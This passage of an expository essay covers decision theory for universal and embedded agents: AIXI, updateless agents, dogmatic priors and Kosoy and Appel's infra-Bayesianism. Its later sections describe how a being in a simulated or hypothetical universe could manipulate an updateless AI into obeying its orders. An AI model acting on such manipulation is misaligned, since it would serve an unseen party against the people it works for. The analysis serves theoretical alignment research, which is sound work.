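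They also defend the choice on principle. CDT treats an act as an intervention from outside, which they think is correct only when the agent really is separate from the system it models. An agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so they think the agent should use whatever its act reveals about that universe. A causal theorist needn't accept this, because a smoker is part of the universe too and can still ask what smoking would cause without supposing that she acts from outside it.

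An FDT agent has to suppose that a fixed function returns something it doesn't return. The embedded agent doesn't know which policy it is running, so it can suppose that it two-boxes by giving more weight to universes in which it is a two-boxer, without imagining false mathematics. This doesn't settle whether the results are what FDT's defenders want. The following cases are informal derivations from the definitions, not published theorems.

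The most encouraging result is for Newcomb's problem, again in the single opaque game, with an agent that has watched the predictor succeed with 1,000 other people. AIXI's actions came from outside every program in its prior, but the new agent's hypotheses give it a brain like everyone else's. The rule "she examines the player and forecasts what that player will do" therefore covers the agent without making the program longer, while making an exception for the agent would lengthen it. Programs that link the agent's choice to the prediction get most of the weight, so the agent one-boxes without believing that its act affects the past.

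The coupling theorem doesn't guarantee this result. It shows that some policies and environments are very similar, not that the agent will give the right weight to a link in a particular problem. In the earlier example, the universe where the predictor has a copy of the policy takes 1,060 bits. A rival universe could have the same policy and a much simpler environment of 50 bits, in which somebody filled the box without consulting any copy. Its structural similarity is zero, but it takes only 1,050 bits in total. Because it is ten bits shorter, its weight is about 1,024 times as large. If both universes fit everything the agent has seen, the link has a weight of about 1 in 1,025, just under the cutoff of 0.001. The agent therefore takes both boxes, despite the 990 bits of similarity in the linked universe.

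The smoking lesion problem is harder for this agent. Suppose it has watched 1,000 other people, and the best explanation of what it saw is a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. This explanation also covers the agent, so when the agent supposes that it smokes, weight moves to universes in which it has the lesion. It therefore refrains from smoking, for the same reason that it one-boxed. Its formula has no term that distinguishes a predictor who models the agent from a gene that merely influences it. Meulemans and colleagues note that their measure of similarity would register any coupling, whatever its cause, and they list shared genes among the natural sources of similarity between agents.

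Like any follower of EDT, this agent can use the tickle defence, but the defence doesn't help in XOR blackmail, where the agent pays on receiving the letter and an FDT agent refuses. The agent therefore agrees with FDT about copies and predictors but can't ignore a correlation that FDT would ignore. It also updates on what it sees before it acts, so it isn't updateless.

### What an act the agent never takes is evidence of

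In these cases, the link between the agent's choice and the prediction depends entirely on the agent's uncertainty about itself, which the grain of truth gradually removes. As the agent learns to predict its own behaviour, it gives nearly all the weight to universes in which it acts as it actually does. If it has become almost certain that it will one-box, conditioning on one-boxing changes almost nothing, but conditioning on two-boxing leaves only the few improbable universes in which it two-boxes. The value of two-boxing then depends entirely on those universes.

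In some of the universes where the agent takes both boxes, it has a slightly different policy, and the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. In others, it has its usual policy and the box is full, but a cosmic ray makes it take both boxes. If the cosmic-ray universes have more than 999 times the weight of the others, the agent puts the probability of a full box, given two-boxing, above 0.999. Two-boxing then looks better than the $1,000,000 it expects from one-boxing, so the link between its choice and the prediction no longer leads it to one-box. Soares and Fallenstein's agent made a similar mistake when it thought that only a damaged agent would take the best option.

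Meulemans and colleagues require the prior to give every possible history a positive probability, so that the agent can always calculate these values. They observe that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition. But if that universe supplied most of the probability of two-boxing, the agent would expect random outcomes after taking both boxes, however good the predictor was. The requirement ensures that the agent can calculate a value for an act it never takes, but not that the value is sensible. FDT's problem with logical counterfactuals therefore reappears as a dependence on the universes that the prior treats as least probable.

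### Beliefs that confirm themselves

The worst case is an agent that believes any departure from its habits would be a disaster, which researchers call a *dogmatic* belief. Like the proof-based agent in the five-and-ten problem, this agent never tries the alternative, so it never finds out that it is wrong.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fixed, non-random policies in any environment, because there are always beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The result applies when agents have to learn what rewards their acts bring, as they usually do outside simple games. Older agents such as AIXI have the same problem, because they can have false beliefs about what an act would cause. Coupled beliefs may make the problem worse, because an embedded agent can also take the mere fact that it departed from its policy as evidence that it lives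 in a bad universe.

The proposition shows that such beliefs exist, but it doesn't show that a universal prior contains them. There is still reason to worry about universal priors, because Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that an unlucky or hostile choice of universal computer can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For prediction alone, this choice changes the bound on errors only by a constant, but nobody knows of a similar guarantee for an agent that acts.

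Meulemans and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI. For some universal computer and some computable environment, such an agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though its prior has a grain of truth. This disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the condition their convergence proof relies on holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes.

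Deliberate exploration could get the agent out of the trap, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling for this. They warn that random exploration is dangerous because an agent may do itself lasting damage. Random exploration could also weaken the link they want the agent to learn. If two copies experiment at different times, each will see its own action change while the other's stays the same.

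The theory is also far from anything someone could build. No program can compute the agent, and its hypotheses are programs that consult an oracle, which no ordinary computer has. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lack the grain-of-truth property, and they don't know how much of the agent's foresight these approximations would keep.

As in the earlier work on reflective oracles, all the agents must share one oracle, whose answers already take account of how every agent will respond to them. Meulemans and colleagues call this a form of "precomputed consistency". This assumption is easier to accept for copies of one program than for an agent and a predictor who have never met. If the predictor consulted a different oracle, the universe containing them both might not be among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent would have no guarantee of learning how the predictor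 makes her forecasts.

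## Can a universal-prior agent be updateless?

An agent can link its choice to a prediction and still take both boxes once it sees the money. The embedded universal agent from the last section can one-box when box B is opaque, but it drops every universe its observations rule out, whereas a UDT agent keeps counting them.

The universal-prior agent therefore chooses differently from UDT in the transparent Newcomb problem. This is an informal derivation from the agent's definition, not a published theorem. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether it would leave box A on seeing both boxes full, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. When the agent sees that box B is full, the universes in which it would leave box A rise to a combined weight of 0.99, but every universe that still has any weight contains a full box B. If the agent supposes that it leaves box A, it expects $1,000,000.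 If it supposes that it takes both, it concludes that the predictor made a mistake and expects $1,001,000. So it takes both, and a predictor who foresees this will usually leave box B empty.

The link between act and forecast is as strong as before in this example, but it no longer matters because the agent can now learn from its act only whether the predictor was right, not how much money there is. Choosing a whole policy at this point wouldn't help either, as we saw with the policy-evidential agent. The agent might suspect that it is inside the predictor's simulation, but it would have no reason to sacrifice anything for the real player, because it maximises only the rewards it receives itself.

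### One policy for every program

The direct remedy is to combine UDT's rule with a universal prior. Dai's 2009 post comes close to this, since his agent has a prior over the programs that might be its universe. If that prior depends on program length, the rule becomes:

π* = argmax_π Σₚ 2^(−|p|) · U(p, π)

Here p is a program for a whole universe, |p| is its length in bits, and U(p, π) is how good that universe's history would be if the agent's outputs followed policy π. If universes with such a predictor have enough weight, the agent leaves box A in the transparent game, because seeing the million doesn't change any of the weights.

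No ordinary program can carry out this calculation, which depends on what infinitely many other programs do. The universes in the sum are ordinary programs, so none of them can contain an agent that carries it out. If nothing in a universe computes the agent's choice, supposing a different choice changes nothing there, and every policy gets the same score. AIXI avoids this problem because its environments take its actions as inputs.

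A reflective oracle would let the universes contain the agent. But the agents researchers have built with such oracles hold the oracle's answers about other players fixed while they compare actions. An updateless agent would have to consider the oracle giving different answers about the agent itself, and would again need logical counterfactuals.

The agent also has to find itself in each universe. AIXI's environments have marked places for its actions and percepts, but a universe program might just track a large number of particles. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel discuss this problem in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Laws of physics don't mention any particular observer, so a hypothesis about what an agent will see needs extra "bridge rules" that connect the particles to its camera and motors. These rules make the hypothesis longer and slower to learn. Kosoy and Appel complain that an agent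 which has to discover them from scratch starts out finding it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust as that it is a robot. An updateless agent needs similar rules to know which events in each universe depend on its policy and to recognise the things it values, as a paperclip maximiser would have to recognise paperclips in a universe made of quantum fields.

Both problems go away if the programs take the agent's whole policy as an input. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a forum post, defines a decision problem this way, as a function that takes a policy and the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. In the transparent game, the function looks up what the policy does on seeing a full box and fills box B accordingly. One could put a universal prior over all computable functions of this kind. The agent would again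 be outside its world, like AIXI, but it would have a definite policy to choose, and we can ask how it would learn.

### Learning with fixed weights

An agent that never changes its weights can still respond to evidence, as in Dai's urn example. As long as its branches don't affect one another, its best policy is to do whatever would look best after updating, and this remains true with a universal prior. For example, suppose one program always shows a 1 and another of equal length tosses a fair coin for each digit. When the agent decides what to do after ten 1s in a row, the first program counts 1,024 times as much as the second, because it was 1,024 times as likely to show them. The agent acts exactly as if it had learned that the first program is probably the true one.

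Something similar holds when the agent's actions influence what it sees. The plan AIXI makes at the start has the highest expected reward under its prior, and updating later gives AIXI no reason to abandon it. So in AIXI's class of environments, where nothing responds to what an agent *would* have done, an updateless agent with the same prior can follow the same policy, and being updateless neither helps nor harms it. But like AIXI, it depends on the choice of universal computer, and this dependence is severe.

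### Bad priors

Leike and Hutter base their warning about the choice of universal computer on two priors that ruin AIXI.

One of these priors makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. Suppose that AIXI lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The new computer reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and flips AIXI's action wherever the mask has a 1. It then runs the rest of the program on the resulting actions. Every mask is equally likely, so the rest of the program receives every action sequence with equal probability, whatever AIXI does. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter regard this computer as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and a longer life would require a different computer.

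The other construction, the *dogmatic prior*, is harder to dismiss. Choose any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior, and let ν be an environment that behaves just like ξ until the agent departs from π, and then gives it zero reward forever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a small number ε, the new prior is:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

As long as AIXI follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no observation can change AIXI's probability for ν, which stays at 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. If ε is 0.01, AIXI remains 99% sure that departing from π leads to hell, and it keeps following π even for an average reward of 0.02.

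A computer with this prior barely differs from the old one, if we measure the difference by the extra bits needed to run one computer's programs on the other. With ε at 0.01, a program for the old computer needs at most seven extra bits to run on the new one, which is negligible for prediction. The old computer needs a description of π to imitate the new one, and this description is longer for a complicated dogma but very short for "do nothing".

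Leike and Hutter use this prior to undermine the usual senses in which AIXI is optimal. AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure called Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is a policy's average reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σᵥ wᵥ · V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in environment ν. An updateless agent would also rank policies this way in these environments. But if we build AIXI with one universal prior and score it with another, it can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal prior gives it almost the highest score. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including AIXI's, is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because for any policy there are environments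 that reward its choices and punish departures from them. They leave open what a good standard for such agents would be.

### When the branches interact

A dogmatic AIXI that accidentally deviated from its policy once and survived would see that ν was false. The updateless agent would respond the same way, as long as its branches didn't affect one another. But predictors can make the branches affect one another, and then evidence may never correct a bad prior.

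Suppose one program describes a universe in which the agent sees only a blank screen. A being there examines the agent's policy and rewards the agent if the policy would make it obey certain orders in *our* universe. An agent that updates discards this program as soon as it sees anything other than a blank screen, but an updateless agent keeps taking the program into account, because its policy for our universe still determines what it gets in the other one.

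Suppose that obedience gains the agent 0.8 in the blank universe and loses it 0.1 on average in ours, ignoring all other programs. The agent should obey if the blank universe has more than one-eighth of the weight of ours, which means that the blank universe's program is less than three bits longer than ours. It might be two bits longer on one universal computer and twenty bits longer on another. No amount of observing our universe changes this comparison.

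This is counterfactual mugging with program lengths in place of a fair coin. Paying Omega has some appeal because everyone agrees that the coin was fair, but nobody has a comparable reason to accept the weights given by a particular universal computer. Demski had this kind of case in mind when he warned about handing control to beings we don't believe exist.

False memories are a further problem, because a program could run the agent on a detailed record of experiments that never took place. The agent's response to the record then has consequences both in that program and in any universe where the experiments were real. Kosoy and Appel object that UDT makes the agent responsible for copies with fake memories, and that this rules out any guarantee of learning, because learning requires an agent to trust its memory. The calculation with the ten 1s doesn't contradict their objection, since it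 relies on the assumption that the branches are independent. A universal prior includes programs in which they aren't, and the agent has to count those too.

### Judging by the worst case

Kosoy and Appel's alternative, *infra-Bayesianism*, doesn't require an agent to describe the predictor exactly. Kosoy argues on the podcast AXRP that an agent is always too big to fit among its own hypotheses, so it can't fully describe a world containing something that predicts it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to everything the agent might see.

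Formally, each hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions. The set must be convex, which means it includes every mixture of its members. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every second bit is zero. The set then contains every distribution in which this is certain, even if the other bits follow a pattern that no program can compute.

The agent has no probabilities for the members of a set, a condition that economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. It judges each policy by the worst member:

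value(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · min_{μ in Hᵢ} E(U | μ, π)

Hᵢ is a hypothesis, wᵢ is its prior weight, and E(U | μ, π) is the expected utility of following π if μ is the true distribution. If every set has just one member, this is ordinary expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent can consider the set of all forecasts that she might have made. Its hypotheses only return observations in response to actions, so none of them can state directly that she will forecast whatever the agent does. Kosoy adds a device to get the same effect. If the agent acts against the forecast, the hypothesis sends it to a state of boundless reward, which the technical posts call "Nirvana":

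| | She forecast one-boxing | She forecast two-boxing | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | Boundless reward | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Boundless reward | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two cells where the forecast is wrong now hold boundless rewards, so neither can be the worst case. The agent therefore plans as though the forecast will be right, and takes one box. The two-boxer's dominance argument no longer applies, because it depends on those two cells having their ordinary payoffs.

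This paradise doesn't exist, but the agent never finds that out because it never sees the predictor make a mistake. AIXI also one-boxed by relying on a false hypothesis that fitted everything it saw. Kosoy and Appel later found a less fanciful version, in which the hypothesis has no possible continuation after a wrong forecast. The minimum over an empty set counts as infinite, so the calculation is the same, but a wrong forecast is now impossible under the hypothesis. *Belief functions and decision theory* mentions another option, in which Nirvana is the maximum ordinary reward at every step forever.

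### Blackmail and mugging

In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent who gave wrong forecasts no probability would reason in much the same way. The theories come apart in XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, which *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through in terms of losses between 0 and 1. Any branch in which the agent contradicts the forecast drops out of the sum and adds no loss. The agent wants the smallest worst-case loss:

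| Policy | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if the forecast is wrong | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR blackmail: pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| XOR blackmail: refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging: pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging: refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

In the blackmail problem, there is a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000 and count as a loss of 1. Paying the blackmailer $1,000 counts as a loss of 0.001. In the mugging, winning $10,000 counts as a loss of 0, getting nothing as 0.990 and paying $100 as 1. The agent refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger, as UDT recommends, whereas EDT gets both wrong by that standard.

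The infra-Bayesian agent also pays after it has seen the coin land tails, although it does update. If it simply updated every distribution in the set, it would forget the prize and refuse. Its actual rule keeps a running total of what it stands to get in the branches that it didn't end up in. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the value of a policy after an observation as

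λ · E_μ(f) + b

where E_μ(f) is the expected reward in the branch that the agent is in, λ is the weight of that branch, and b is the value from the other branches. Apply this to the mugging, leaving out a final rescaling. After tails, λ is ½. If the agent's policy is to pay and Omega has forecast this, b is half of $10,000, so paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950. If its policy is to refuse and Omega has forecast that, b is zero and refusing is worth nothing. These are the same values as before the toss.

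So an agent can update and still behave updatelessly, but its update, unlike Bayes's rule, then depends on its utilities and on what it would have done in branches it didn't see.

### An untested forecast

The device works only if the agent has some chance of proving the forecast wrong, and in the standard transparent Newcomb problem it may have none. Suppose the agent would leave box A behind if it saw both boxes full, but the predictor forecasts that it would take both and so leaves box B empty. The agent never sees box B full, so it cannot prove the forecast wrong, and it gets at most $1,000. The predictor could make this forecast whatever the agent's policy is, so every sensible policy has a worst case of $1,000 and the agent has no reason to prefer leaving box A behind.

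The result changes if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box B, and leaves it empty only if she forecasts two-boxing. An agent that would take only the empty box can prove her wrong as soon as she shows it one. Seeing an empty box therefore can't be the worst case, so the agent expects a full one, takes both boxes, and leaves with $1,001,000.

Kosoy calls the condition behind this *pseudocausality*. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in situations with probability zero. This could serve as a new definition of a fair problem, but Kosoy isn't sure that it is good enough.

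Kosoy and Appel found two repairs. One gives the impossible situations infinitely small probabilities, which complicates the mathematics a lot. The other adds noise, so that box B is occasionally full whatever the forecast was. A wrong forecast then has some chance of being tested, and the agent leaves box A behind. The agent can supply the noise itself by sometimes acting at random, as learning algorithms often do. Kosoy told AXRP that both repairs seem a little "hacky". The noise is at least realistic, since few real predictors can guarantee that a situation will never arise.

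Kosoy says that an agent that faces pseudocausal problems repeatedly will eventually do as well as UDT, provided that its prior includes the relevant hypothesis. Infra-Bayesianism removes the need for an exact model of the predictor, but the agent still needs a hypothesis that links the predictor's forecasts to the agent's actions, with enough weight to influence what the agent does. The choice of prior can also still do harm. An ordinary Bayesian prior is the special case in which every set has one member, so Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is an infra-Bayesian prior too.

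### From theory to programs

Most work on infra-Bayesianism has been theoretical. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options. Each option has its own unknown set of distributions, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set every time. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves a bound on how far it falls short of the best guaranteed result. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies the computational side of problems where the learner must discover such a set.

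Aryal and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold $10 and the transparent box holds $1. The agent one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is optimal. But they gave it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and EDT has the same cutoff. The test therefore shows that the program works, but not that an agent could discover the link between its choice and the prediction for itself.

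Their other experiments show that planning for the worst can protect an agent from catastrophe, but gives up a lot in a world that is mostly harmless. An agent chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better option also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats whether the world is risky as Knightian uncertainty and plans for the worst, while the Bayesian agent assigns it a probability. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian thought only 1% were, the Bayesian suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian. With the right prior, the Bayesian did just as well as the infra-Bayesian. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian knew it, the infra-Bayesian's typical shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian.

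### Finding the agent in physics

The infra-Bayesian agents described so far are outside their worlds and exchange actions and observations with them, whereas *infra-Bayesian physicalism* places the agent inside its world. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and about what every program outputs. The *bridge transform* then determines which of those programs the physical universe is running. The agent locates itself by checking where the universe runs the agent's source code, and on which inputs, so it doesn't need separate bridge rules.

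The transform is based on the idea that the universe is running a program if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is red with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so by a theorem of Kosoy and Appel, the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved identically in both cases, this upper bound would be 1. The transform never proves that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the physics could still reveal that it is.

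This partly answers MacAskill's doubt that there is a fact about which algorithm a system runs. The answer still depends on the agent's hypothesis about how physics and computation are connected, and Kosoy and Appel ask whether it is fully objective. The answer also requires Knightian uncertainty about what programs output, because with ordinary probabilities the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

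Physicalism changes UDT's rule to protect learning. When the agent evaluates a policy, it takes responsibility for its response to a history only if the universe really ran the agent through the earlier steps of that history, so a copy that wakes up with fake memories doesn't count. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative.

They also expect physicalism to help against a hostile version of the blank-screen case, in which a powerful being in another possible universe simulates an AI's surroundings to influence it. If the AI is like AIXI, the simulation may seem more probable to it than reality, because the being can make the bridge rules very simple. The simulation can agree with every observation for years, then depart from reality when it suits the being. Without bridge rules, this kind of hypothesis loses its main advantage, though it doesn't disappear.

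The theory requires an agent's preferences to obey a *monotonicity principle*, by which running more computations can never make things worse. A selfish agent must therefore regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to an extra copy of itself, however miserable the copy's life. Most people, however, can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution Kosoy knows of involves accepting something strange.

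There is also no physicalist counterpart of AIXI. The measure that Kosoy and Appel use to rank agents applies only to programs, and they expect that for any program some other program would score higher. AIXI couldn't learn to be a physicalist either, because a physicalist's prior refers to the agent's own source code and AIXI has none. Kosoy and Appel write that a natural universal prior over physicalist hypotheses still needs to be defined, as does any guarantee of how well such an agent would learn. A year after the theory appeared, Kosoy reported little progress on these problems.
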